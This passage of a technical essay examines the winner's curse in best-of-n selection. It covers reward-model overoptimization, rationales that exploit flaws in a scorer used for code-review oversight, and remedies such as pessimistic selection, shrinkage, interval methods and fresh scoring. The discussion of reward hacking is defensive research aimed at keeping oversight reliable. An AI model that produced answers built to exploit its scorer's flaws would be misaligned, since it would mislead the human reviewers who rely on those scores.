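Gao and colleagues showed that independent normal noise could not explain the decline. They attributed most of it to extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection favors responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep preferring them even when the extra length adds nothing. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the curve might not hold for models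 that could. This warning matters more now because today's models are far more capable.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the related curve for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. However, Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found that declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

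They also had four reward models score 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics datasets. When the reward models saw both question and answer, there was no statistically supported decline in accuracy. One model's accuracy did decline on MATH-500 when it saw only the answers, peaking at n = 4 and falling 6 percentage points by n = 256. The drop almost disappeared when a placeholder replaced the missing question, so the unfamiliar format seems to have caused it, not the lack of information. A scoring prompt that leaves out the code under review could create the same problem.

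### Coverage and rare, large errors

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why a scorer that is accurate on average can still fail under strong selection. Their analysis depends on coverage, which describes how readily the model produces good responses. If there is one best response and the model writes it with probability p, the coverage coefficient C is 1/p, so a high C means that good responses are rare. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary responses. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the chosen response falls short of the best by at most

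C / n + √(n × ε²).

As n grows, the pool is more likely to contain a good response, so the first term falls. It is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one, so the second term rises. If ε² is 0.01, the typical error is only 0.1, but the scores of 1% of responses could still be off by a full point, since 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. At n = 100, the pool will probably contain at least one of these responses, and the second term equals 1.

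This is a worst-case bound, so a real system may do much better. But Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n selection does decline at about this rate in some cases. They also observed declines in practice, though only with weak scorers. In their test, the language model Phi-3-Mini answered GSM8K problems, and a reward model chose among 8,192 answers to each. With the smallest reward model, accuracy was 5.6% lower than without selection. With the three larger ones, it was 4% to 13% higher.

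### Pessimistic selection

To avoid the decline, Huang and colleagues propose limiting how much selection can favour any one response. Their method gives each response the weight

max(0, (score − λ) / β),

where β sets the degree of caution and the method chooses λ so that the weights average 1. It then draws a response with probability proportional to its weight. A response that scores above the rest becomes more likely, but only up to a limit that does not depend on n.

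In the exploit example, with β = 0.1 and exploits scoring 1.0, this method would return an exploit about 4% of the time, no matter how many rationales it sampled. The chosen rationale's average true value would stay at about 0.70, whereas with top-score selection it falls to 0.335 at n = 256. Top-score selection with n = 4 does slightly better than this method, at 0.706.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with three tasks and four reward models. Pessimistic selection had higher average accuracy than choosing the best of 8,192 in eight of twelve comparisons, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. They used the best β they found but did not tune n for best-of-n selection, which favours their method. In practice β also needs tuning, because its ideal value depends on C and ε, which a developer usually does not know.

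In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute how much this method gains. Huang and colleagues judged best-of-n selection by average true reward and proved that it can be suboptimal even with the ideal n. Sriraman and Block instead judge it by how often the chosen response beats an ordinary one, and measure the scorer's error by how often it ranks pairs wrongly. They prove that best-of-n selection with a well-chosen n is already optimal by these standards. They agree that too large an n makes the choice worse, and propose another variant that prevents this.

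### Softened selection

Softened selection also picks a rationale at random, but with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every rationale is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches top-score selection. With λ = 10, the system would pick the 0.96-scoring rationale from the code review 22% of the time and report a bug 59% of the time. Two runs on the same sixteen rationales could therefore give opposite verdicts, which is a drawback in oversight.

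In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) tested softened selection as a defence against what they call the winner's curse. In one experiment, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and altered the proxy scores of the top 5% so that higher scores went with lower true rewards. From about n = 50, softened selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than choosing the top-scoring response, but finding that λ required the true rewards. Aminian and colleagues found that softening helps most when the scorer is poor.

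### Tuning n

The simplest remedy is to stop before the decline begins. Khalaf and colleagues locate the peak by finding where the derivative of the winner's true reward with respect to n is zero:

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

Increasing n slightly makes the chosen rationale more likely to come from above the e^(−1/n) quantile of the reward model's scores and less likely to come from below it. At n = 16 this quantile is 0.94. If the average true reward peaks at n = 16, the gain from choosing more often from the top 6% therefore equals the loss from choosing less often from the rest. The HedgeTune algorithm finds the n at which this gain and loss are equal, using a sample of responses with known true rewards.

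The true reward can have more than one turning point as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it can have at most one. Suppose rationales are right if their scores rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.001%, and wrong otherwise. Top-score selection is then right 40% of the time at n = 1, 60% at n = 3, almost never at n = 100 and almost always at n = 1,000,000. If Q itself has only one peak, which is the condition Gui and colleagues give, a developer can safely stop increasing n when the true reward first declines.

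A developer can look for the peak in accuracy by reusing one pool of scored rationales for every n. If the pool holds 256 rationales for a labelled case, the highest-scored one has a 16/256 chance of being in a random group of sixteen, and is chosen whenever it is. The second-highest is chosen when it is in the group and the highest is not. Applying the same reasoning to every rank gives the expected accuracy at n = 16. The same method works for any n up to 256, but not for larger n.

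Gui and colleagues use half the labelled data to decide whether and where to cap n, and the other half to measure the benefit, because choosing n and judging the result on the same cases would itself be a form of selection. Their measure of quality at the top of the ranking was about as good as ordinary rank accuracy at predicting where a cap would help. The cap was competitive with a form of softened selection.

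### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

If sampling more responses makes the choice worse because some are unlike the reward model's training data, a system could lower the scores of those responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar responses, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a response is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward and selects the response with the highest adjusted reward.

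They trained the network only on responses to GSM8K problems but also tested it on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

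The penalty improved accuracy on all three sets. On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone had peaked at 79.3% at a smaller n, so the penalty prevented the decline and raised accuracy slightly above that peak. But on the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best. Those results are stronger evidence that the reward model had become misleading than that the penalty corrects it well.

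The method needs prompts and sampled responses, and it needs labels only to choose the size of the penalty. It cannot detect a flaw in the reward model that also raises the scores of ordinary responses. It also penalizes unusual responses, which may make it a poor fit for finding bugs. If only one rationale in sixteen identifies a fault, that rationale may well be the most unusual.

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, discard answers that few samples reach and then choose the highest-scored of the rest. They prove that this method's performance does not degrade as n grows, and it beat both voting and best-of-n selection on mathematics problems. Filtering by frequency works when a rare exploit leads to a rare answer. When there are only two possible verdicts, an exploit shares its verdict with many ordinary rationales, so the filter will often let it through.

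### What should hold for rationales

These experiments also involved choosing among responses, not rationales. The formulas for the winner's position, the distance and the false-acceptance limit should still apply to rationales, because they depend only on drawing candidates independently and scoring them. The formulas would need changes if a system gave each reviewer different instructions.

No one has tested where the peak falls for rationales, whether the 2022 curve applies to them, or whether the proposed remedies help. A decline in argument quality may also affect verdicts less than it affects answers to mathematics problems. If rationales that exploit the reward model reach the right verdict half the time, a system that always selects one will still be right half the time, although the human reviewer will receive a bad argument every time.

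Training could make exploits much more common than one in a hundred. If developers train a reward model to write rationales that a scorer rates highly, then use the same scorer to choose among them, training will already have favoured rationales that the scorer overrates. If 10% of rationales exploit a flaw in the scorer, a pool of sixteen contains at least one of them 81% of the time.

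## How far should the winning score be shrunk?

If only part of a winning score's lead is real, the obvious correction is to subtract the rest. Shrinkage does this by pulling an estimate towards an average, and it pulls noisier estimates further. Smith and Winkler recommended doing this with Bayes' rule, which combines a new measurement with a prior, meaning what the developer believed before seeing the measurement. For rationales, the prior describes how good they usually are and how much they vary in quality.

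Let the prior be a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t. Let the score s be the true value plus an independent normal error with standard deviation e. Bayes' rule then gives an average of the score and the prior mean, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

corrected value = (s/e² + m/t²) / (1/e² + 1/t²).

Multiplying top and bottom by t²e² makes the weight on the score t²/(t² + e²), which is the reliability ratio h². The formula becomes

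corrected value = m + h² × (s − m).

In the earlier example, m was 0.70, t was 0.05 and e was 0.10, so h² was 0.2. A winner that scored 0.90 is 0.20 above the prior mean. The correction keeps a fifth of that gap, or 0.04, which gives 0.74, the average true value of winners with that score. The true values of individual winners vary around 0.74 with a standard deviation of t × √(1 − h²), or 0.045.

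The formula suits scores that measure the quality of an argument. If the score is the probability that a verdict is right, shrinking the six "bug" scores separately still leaves six different probabilities for a single fact, and recalibrating on labelled cases works better.

### When shrinking changes the choice

If every score has the same reliability ratio, shrinkage moves the scores closer together but keeps them in the same order, so the system chooses the same rationale and reports a lower score for it. With the figures above, the top score in the code review falls from 0.96 to 0.75, and the lowest of the sixteen rises from 0.55 to 0.67.

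The order can change if some scores are noisier than others. Keep the prior mean at 0.70 and the true spread at 0.05, and compare two rationales:

| Score | Standard deviation of its error | h² | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.775 |

The rationale with the lower score is now the better choice. The errors could differ this much if the system scored one rationale once and averaged nine scores for the other, since averaging nine scores with independent errors of 0.15 reduces the error to 0.05.

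A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online post about Smith and Winkler's remedy, gives another example, in which ten boxes of gold coins are labeled with the number of coins plus a random error. One label reads 50 and is almost exact. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels can be wrong by up to 20, and the highest reads 60. The box marked 50 is therefore the best choice.

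Unlike the labels on the boxes, a reward model's scores don't include the size of their error, so the developer has to estimate it.

### Estimating the reliability ratio

The usual way to measure noise is to measure the same thing more than once. For rationales, the procedure would be:

1. Score each rationale r times in separate calls, and use its average as its score.
2. Calculate W, the variance of the repeated scores around their own rationale's average.
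3. Calculate B, the variance of those averages across the rationales on a case.
4. Subtract W/r from B. Even equally good rationales would have averages that differed by this much, so the remainder estimates t².
5. Divide the remainder by B to get h² for the averaged scores.

The developer should pool these variances over many cases, because a variance estimated from sixteen values has a standard error of about 37%. The developer can also estimate the prior mean from past cases.

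This procedure misses any error the scorer makes every time it reads the same text. If the scorer overrates fluent writing, it will overrate a fluent rationale in all r calls. Because this error doesn't vary between calls, the procedure will count it as a real difference in quality.

Error that persists across repeats can lead the developer to shrink the winning score far too little. Suppose the error variance of 0.0100 in the example consists of 0.0060 that persists and 0.0040 that changes from call to call. With four calls per rationale, the changing part falls to 0.0010, and the averages have a variance of 0.0025 + 0.0060 + 0.0010 = 0.0095. The developer subtracts only the 0.0010 and concludes that h² is 0.0085/0.0095, or 0.89. The correct figure is 0.0025/0.0095, or 0.26. A winning average of 0.90 would shrink only to 0.88, when it should shrink to 0.75. More repeats would not help, because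 they reduce only the part of the error that the developer already subtracts.

Changing the scoring prompt, criteria or scorer between repeats would expose some of these persistent errors, but not those that all the versions share. *MÖVE* showed that a judge can be consistent and still be wrong.

Hu and Tang had an easier problem, because they could calculate the noise in their scores from the answers to the test questions. Using only the records of a single run, they estimated h² with an average error of 0.10. With 16 selection questions, the winners' measured leads were 5.0 percentage points too high on average. Shrinking the leads by the estimated h² brought the average within 0.6 points of the result on other questions. Estimates from individual runs were imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

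Shrinkage also doesn't remove error that all the candidates share. If the scorer adds 0.05 to every score, it raises both the winning score and the prior mean calculated from past scores, so the corrected value is still 0.05 too high. Hu and Tang found that, across 151 complete runs, shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement, but errors in the reported gains still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings because all the candidates shared the remaining error.

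### Does a Bayesian need to correct for selection?

The shrinkage formula does not contain n, so a score of 0.90 becomes 0.74 whether it is the only score or the highest of 10,000. Larger pools need larger corrections only because their winners score higher.

The statistician A. P. Dawid drew attention to this in 1994. A Bayesian estimate is "already fully conditioned on the data", so it should be the same whether someone chose the option in advance or because it scored highest. Many frequentist statisticians disagree because they judge a method by how often it errs over repeated use with the true values held fixed, and selection matters by that standard. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, calls this disagreement Dawid's selection paradox, although a referee pointed out that it is logical from a Bayesian perspective.

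Senn's simulation shows why Dawid's argument works. In each of 1,000 runs, Senn drew ten true values with a variance of 1 and measured them with an error variance of 4, which makes h² 0.2, as in the example above. In half the runs Senn kept a random option, and in the other half the one with the highest measurement. The selected options had higher measurements, but a given measurement implied the same true value in both groups. The slope of true value against measurement was 0.19 for the random options and 0.20 for the selected ones.

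The number of competitors does not matter in this simulation because the prior already describes the whole population of options, so the nine other measurements add no information about the winner. But few people know a population that well. Senn (2012) points out in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* that it might take hundreds or thousands of known true effects to establish a prior as precisely as a formula implies.

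Dawid's argument also requires the Bayesian to use all the relevant data. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), a correct prior is enough when a company tests many different product changes and launches those that do well. The company must also correct for selection if it tests one change many times and uses only the tests that went well.

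Sampling sixteen new rationales for each case is like the company's tests of different changes, while scoring one rationale sixteen times and keeping the highest score is like its repeated tests of one change. With the earlier figures and independent errors, that highest score would average 0.877, and shrinking it would give 0.735. The rationales would be worth only 0.70 on average, because the system chose among scores of the same rationale. A Bayesian estimate that used all sixteen scores would avoid this overestimate.

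### What a wrong prior does

A wrong prior brings the bias back. If the developer believes that rationales average 0.80 when they really average 0.70, a score of 0.90 shrinks to 0.82 instead of 0.74. In general, any error in the prior mean shifts the corrected value by 1 − h² times that error, so the prior matters most when the scores are noisy and shrinkage is most needed. A wrong reliability ratio also changes the result. Even with the correct prior mean, using an h² of 0.5 instead of 0.2 would give 0.80.

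Dawid accepted that the Bayesian answer could be unreasonable in some problems, but according to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), he blamed a poor choice of prior rather than Bayes' rule.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) shows that a prior chosen for convenience can perform badly. The paper studis US neighbourhoods ranked by how much children from poorer families earn as adults. A common approach, empirical Bayes, estimates the prior from the data, usually assuming it is normal. The true effects were not quite normal, and in simulations based on these data, empirical Bayes reduced the overstatement but did not remove it. Its intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area, and did worse on average where the normal distribution fitted worse.

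### Good cases and generous scores

The simple prior is also the same for every code change. But one change may be easy to analyse, so that all its rationales are good, or the scorer may score every rationale for a particular change too high. Either would raise all sixteen scores together.

A hierarchical prior represents this with two levels. Cases vary around an overall mean, and the rationales on a case vary around that case's average. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical analysis too, as *The optimizer's curse* points out. For rationales, the correction has two parts:

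corrected value = m + h² × (s − case average) + c × (case average − m).

Here, the case average is the mean of the n scores, and c is the share of its departure from m that is real. If the cases' true averages have variance a² and the shared errors have variance g², then

c = (a² + t²/n) / (a² + g² + (t² + e²)/n).

Suppose the sixteen scores on a case average 0.80 instead of the usual 0.70, and the winner has 0.95. In past cases, the averages varied with a standard deviation of about 0.05 beyond what sampling would produce. If all of that extra variation is real, c is 0.81 and the winner's corrected value is also 0.81. If it is all shared error, c is 0.05 and the corrected value is 0.73.

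Both calculations use the same sixteen scores, so we cannot tell from the scores which value is right. Scores from thousands of other cases would not help, because we can estimate only the sum a² + g² from them. Estimating a² and g² separately requires outside evidence of how good the rationales on a case are.

A hierarchical prior also makes the other scores matter again, as Senn shows with a class of chemically similar drugs. The prior mean is 0, one drug measures 3, and the others average 1. If the error variance is half the prior variance, simple shrinkage reduces the top drug's score to 2. If the prior instead assumes that all drugs in the class are equally effective, the estimate falls to 1.27 with five drugs in the class and 1.01 with 100. If half of the prior variance is between classes and half within them, the estimate stays at 2 for any number of drugs. Senn found this dependence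 on how the prior variance is split "a little disturbing", because someone measuring a single drug would never need to choose the split, but it affects the estimate once there is a second drug.

Dawid's argument is compatible with the overconfidence that Zhuang, Su and colleagues measured in selected responses, because selection bias depends on how the candidates' true values are related. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) defines this bias as the difference between the winner's expected true value given only its score and its expected true value given also that the score was the highest. If the true values are independent, the difference is zero. If cases differ in difficulty, a score of 0.85 that beat 31 others is evidence of a hard case, so the expected true value is lower once we know the score was the highest. A Bayesian with the right hierarchical prior would use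 all 32 scores and avoid the bias.

### When a few options really are much better

A normal prior treats very good options as extremely rare, so it shrinks their scores too much if they are fairly common. Mudd and colleagues designed hybrid shrinkage for this problem at Meta, whose teams run thousands of A/B tests. It starts with one prior variance for all tests, then adjusts it for each result. In the notation used here, it replaces t² with

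((s − m)² + t²) / 4.

The further a score is from the prior mean, the larger this variance becomes and the less the method shrinks the score. With the figures from the example, the two methods give:

| Score | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Mudd and colleagues tested the method on 167 experiments that the company had later repeated with new participants. Compared with no correction, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average gap between the original estimate and the repeat by 12%, and hybrid shrinkage reduced it by 21%. Part of the remaining gap must be noise in the repeats. In simulations, ordinary shrinkage did best when its prior was exactly right. When the true effects had very heavy tails, it did worse than no correction, and hybrid shrinkage did better than both.

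Hybrid shrinkage leaves extreme scores mostly intact, which is appropriate if a few rationales are truly exceptional, for instance because they alone trace the bug, but not if the extreme scores come from large scoring errors. A rationale worth 0.30 that exploits the scorer and gets 1.00 would keep a corrected score of 0.91. Ordinary shrinkage would give it 0.76, which is also far too high. In an A/B test, very large errors are unlikely because each result averages many users' behaviour. A reward model's score is not averaged in this way, so a developer should check some of the highest-scored rationales by hand before adopting hybrid shrinkage.

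### Inference on winners

Some methods avoid priors. They give an interval that contains the winner's true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%, whatever the true values are.

The winner's score had to be higher than the runner-up's, so Andrews and colleagues treat it as a draw from a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. Their estimate is the true value that would make the observed score the median of this cut-off distribution. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

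They aim for the median because an estimate that is right on average may not exist. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) proves that none exists for results that researchers report only when statistically significant, and cites a similar proof for the better of two treatments.

The correction depends heavily on the runner-up. The table applies the method to a winning score of 0.90 with independent errors of 0.10.

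| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.57 | −0.95 to 1.05 |
| 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.15 to 1.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.51 to 1.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 |

When the runner-up is far behind, selection hardly matters and the method gives the ordinary interval, but when the top two scores are close, the interval can be wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1. In the running example, the runner-up of sixteen averages about 0.84, so the interval would often be too wide to be informative.

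*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) states the same condition in terms of p-values. A p-value here is the probability of scoring at least this high if the true value equalled some benchmark. To conclude at the 10% level that the winner beats the benchmark, its p-value must be less than a tenth of the runner-up's. With a benchmark of 0.70 and errors of 0.10, a score of 0.90 passes only if the runner-up scored below about 0.77.

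Andrews and colleagues' two applications show how much the size of the winner's lead matters. JOBSTART, a US job-training programme, ran at 13 sites, one of which raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. Simulations based on the trial suggested that the winning site's estimate would be too high nearly 90% of the time. But in the trial itself, the winner was so far ahead that the correction changed its estimate by at most $3. A later replication at 12 other sites failed, and the researchers conclude that the winner's curse alone cannot explain why.

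Many neighbourhoods in the data had estimates close to those of the selected ones. The uncorrected estimate put children in the selected neighbourhoods 12.25 percentile points higher in adult income rank than children in the average neighbourhood where families with housing vouchers lived. The correction lowered this to 8.19 points and widened the average interval from 1.13 points to 21.46.

To get shorter intervals, Andrews and colleagues propose a hybrid method, unrelated to hybrid shrinkage. It first builds an interval around each estimate, wide enough that at least 99.5% of the time every interval contains its true value. It then applies the cut-off calculation, assuming that the winner's true value lies inside its interval. In the neighbourhood data, this gave an estimate of 10.27 and intervals 3.58 points wide. For sixteen rationales with errors of 0.10, the hybrid interval around a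 score of 0.90 would always lie between 0.54 and 1.26.

The hybrid method's shorter interval has a weaker guarantee. It is right 95% of the time on average over whichever options win, whereas the cut-off method is right 95% of the time for each option, counting only the occasions when that option wins. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that the stronger guarantee is necessary when the question is about one particular option, such as a drug that won a trial. The average guarantee is usually enough for a reward model, because it samples new rationales for every case and no rationale competes twice.

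### The zoom correction

Both methods need normally distributed errors whose sizes and correlations the developer knows or can estimate. The zoom correction in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) requires only a limit on how likely errors of each size are, and it allows the errors to depend on each other in any way. Allowing dependence matters for rationales because a scorer that misreads the length check will misjudge many of them at once.

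The simplest safe method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate equally among the options. For a 95% interval with sixteen rationales, each gets 5%/16, or about 0.3%. The zoom correction gives less of the error rate to options too far behind to have had a real chance, which leaves more for the close competitors and shortens the winner's interval. If every competitor is far behind, the interval shrinks to the ordinary uncorrected one.

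Zrnic and Fithian applied the zoom method to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare language models in pairs. Each comparison affects two models' scores, so the scores depend on each other in complicated ways. The zoom interval for the leading model's score was shorter than the Bonferroni interval. In simulations with normal errors, the zoom and hybrid methods gave intervals of similar length, but the hybrid intervals became longer relative to the zoom intervals when there were many options.

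For sixteen noisy rationales, though, the zoom correction would not help. With errors of 0.10, the Bonferroni interval is the winning score plus or minus 0.30. The version of the zoom correction that allows any dependence raises the lower limit only if some option trails the winner by more than four times that margin, or 1.18, which is impossible when scores lie between 0 and 1. A winner with a score of 0.90 would therefore get a lower limit of 0.60 under either correction.

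Bakshi and colleagues instead change the selection itself. Their method picks an option at random, strongly favoring high scores, much like softened selection. The developer sets how much score the system may lose on average by not always taking the top option. Because the probability of each choice is known exactly, the method can correct for the selection without the very long intervals of the cut-off method, which were about six times as long in one of their simulations.

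| Method | What it gives | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | A corrected value and its spread | A correct prior and error size |
| Cut-off method | An estimate, and an interval valid for the particular option that won | Normal errors of known size |
| Hybrid method | An estimate, and an interval valid on average over winners | Normal errors of known size |
| Zoom correction | An interval valid on average over winners | A limit on the size of errors |
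| Randomized selection | An interval valid for the option chosen | Roughly normal errors and a random choice |

All the methods without a prior define an option's true value as the average of its possible measurements. For a trial or an A/B test, that average is what we want to know. For a rationale, it is the average score the scorer would give if it scored the same text many times. If the scorer always overrates fluent arguments, a 95% interval for a fluent argument will contain the inflated average 95% of the time but may contain the argument's real quality much less often.

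## What can fresh scores and labelled cases correct that shrinkage cannot?

Shrinkage corrects a winning score by calculation, so its accuracy depends on the developer's assumptions about the noise. The system can instead choose a rationale using one set of scores, score that rationale again, and report the new score. The new score is called fresh because it was not used to make the choice.

Selection favours high errors in the winning score, but the fresh score has a new error that played no part in the selection. If this new error is unrelated to the old one and averages zero, the fresh score is right on average for any n, and the developer needs no prior or reliability ratio.

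When the same model scores both times, the new error is usually related to the old one. In the earlier example, 0.0060 of the 0.0100 error variance persisted between calls and 0.0040 changed. On average, 20% of the winner's lead at n = 16 is therefore real, 48% is persistent error, and 32% is error that changes between calls, which is the only part a second call removes.

| Reported score | Average | Overstatement |
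|---|---|---|
| Winning score | 0.897 | 0.158 |
| Fresh score from the same scorer | 0.834 | 0.095 |
| Fresh score from a scorer with unrelated errors | 0.739 | 0 |

If the first scorer also rates every rationale 0.05 too high, the first two rows are each another 0.05 too high, and calling the same scorer again does not correct this. A different scorer helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

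Even a fresh score with unrelated errors is imprecise for a single case. In the example, its error has a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.045 for a correctly shrunk score, so the system would need to average five independent fresh scores to match shrinkage. Over 400 cases, though, the average gap between winning and fresh scores would have a standard error of less than 0.01, which is small enough to measure the pipeline's overstatement well.

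A fresh score is also no longer unbiased once the system uses it to decide what to report. Suppose the system reports a winner only if its fresh score is at least 0.80, and otherwise starts again. In the example, the rationales that pass would have an average fresh score of about 0.87 but an average true value of only about 0.76, even with the better scorer.

### When the second model is wrong in the same way

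Researchers often treat sample splitting, which means choosing with one part of the data and evaluating with another, as a cure for the optimizer's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that it can fail completely if the evaluation relies on a model's predictions. They study decisions such as which treatment to give a patient, where nobody observes what the other options would have done, so analysts often train a model to predict those outcomes.

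Let R be the model's predicted outcome for an option minus the true average outcome. The expected overstatement of a decision rule is then the average of R over the options that the rule chooses:

overstatement = average of R(case, chosen option).

Training a second model on separate data makes the random part of its errors independent of the choice. But if both models overrate the same options, the selection rule will choose those options and the second model's high scores will seem to confirm the choice.

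Their first example has a single dose between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line until the dose reaches 0.9, then falls steeply to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited, perfectly measured data from randomly assigned doses. The fitted line is highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts 95% of the greatest possible benefit, but the true benefit is zero. Across all doses the line's typical error is only 18% of the greatest benefit, and moving the peak closer to 1 makes the line more accurate on average without removing the error at a dose of 1. Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves give the same line.

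A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the second example, nearly all past refugees went to city B, and one characteristic improves a person's chance of work equally in cities A and B. It is hard to tell from the data whether the characteristic helps everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small to prevent overfitting, therefore splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The resulting rule sends people with high values of the characteristic to B and people with low values to A, but the predicted gain doesn't exist. New data from the same source would lead to the same split.

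Bastani and colleagues then simulated the placement of refugees in 43 US locations. They made employment depend on the person and the place but not on the match between them, so no assignment that filled every location could beat random placement. Models trained on 33,000 simulated refugees still predicted gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in published studies of real placement. Evaluating with models trained on resampled data did not change the false gain for one type of model, reduced it for another and mostly removed it for a third, though that type was unreliable in other set-ups.

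The simulation does not show that the real placement systems fail. The researchers behind one of them have since produced estimates that do not rely on predicted outcomes, and Bastani and colleagues say these rigorously establish gains. But the practice they criticize is common. They examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*. Of these, 53 evaluated their rules with a model, and 35 of those 53 used the same model that had made the choices.

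A reward model can fail in the same way. If most fluent arguments in the training data were sound, two scorers trained on separate halves of the data may both learn to reward fluency. When the system then uses one scorer to pick a rationale that is fluent but wrong, the other also scores it highly.

The remedy is to compare the choice with real outcomes. For refugees, that means counting only the people who had already been sent by chance to the city the rule would choose for them, and giving more weight to those whose placement was less likely. The resulting estimate is unbiased but very noisy, because with 43 locations few people match. A developer of reward models has an easier task, because the right verdict on a labelled case is known and all sixteen rationales can be marked right or wrong, whichever one the system picks.

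Correcting the estimate does not improve the choice. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) therefore proposes selecting rules partly by their chance of passing a later test on real outcomes, which favours rules that depart less from current practice.

### Selection that repeats on the same questions

Labelled cases can also lose their value if a developer keeps using them to make selections. Hu and Tang tested this by reusing the same selection questions for 20 rounds in loops where a model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, a "greedy" loop adopted the best of four new versions of the instructions if it scored higher than the current one. They also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used.

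They fixed the hypotheses and design before the main runs, and ran each setting eight times. The tasks were solving arithmetic problems (GSM8K), classifying questions by type (TREC) and identifying what a bank's customer wants (Banking77). The table shows by how many percentage points the final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on the other 600, and how much the accuracy on those 600 improved.

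| Task and model size | Score too high by, 16 questions | 64 questions | 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

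The scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. More questions clearly produced better instructions on TREC but not on the other two tasks. On Banking77, the loops with 16 questions raised their own score by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell slightly.

The error grew as the loops reused their questions. With 16 questions, the current instruction's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20, after allowing for how easy the questions were for the starting instruction. With 256 questions, the average error rose only from 0.0 to 1.7 points.

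Yet with 16 questions, the gains from changing an instruction that the loop had already selected were overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in the researchers' model of fresh questions. A measured gain is the new version's score minus the current version's, so a lucky current score lowers the measured gain of every rewrite. If the current instruction scores 10 points too high, a rewrite that is truly 5 points better and is scored accurately will look 5 points worse, and the loop will reject it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it but do not show how many real improvements the loop rejects because of it. Drawing new questions every round avoids the problem, but it did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it, with three runs.

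They also tried stricter rules for adopting a change. One rule, which resembles fresh scoring, chose the best version on half the selection questions and adopted it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. With 16 questions, loops using this rule ended 1.6 points below greedy loops on average (standard error 1.2). Loops using a Bayesian rule with a prior from earlier runs ended 2.1 points below (standard error 1.1). Loops using a conventional significance test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below greedy loops on TREC with the two model sizes, mostly because they adopted almost no changes. None of the rules reliably improved whole runs, although some had improved single decisions on new questions.

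Having only eight questions in each half weakened the confirmation rule. So did the loop's reuse of the same halves in every round, because the second half was soon no longer fresh.

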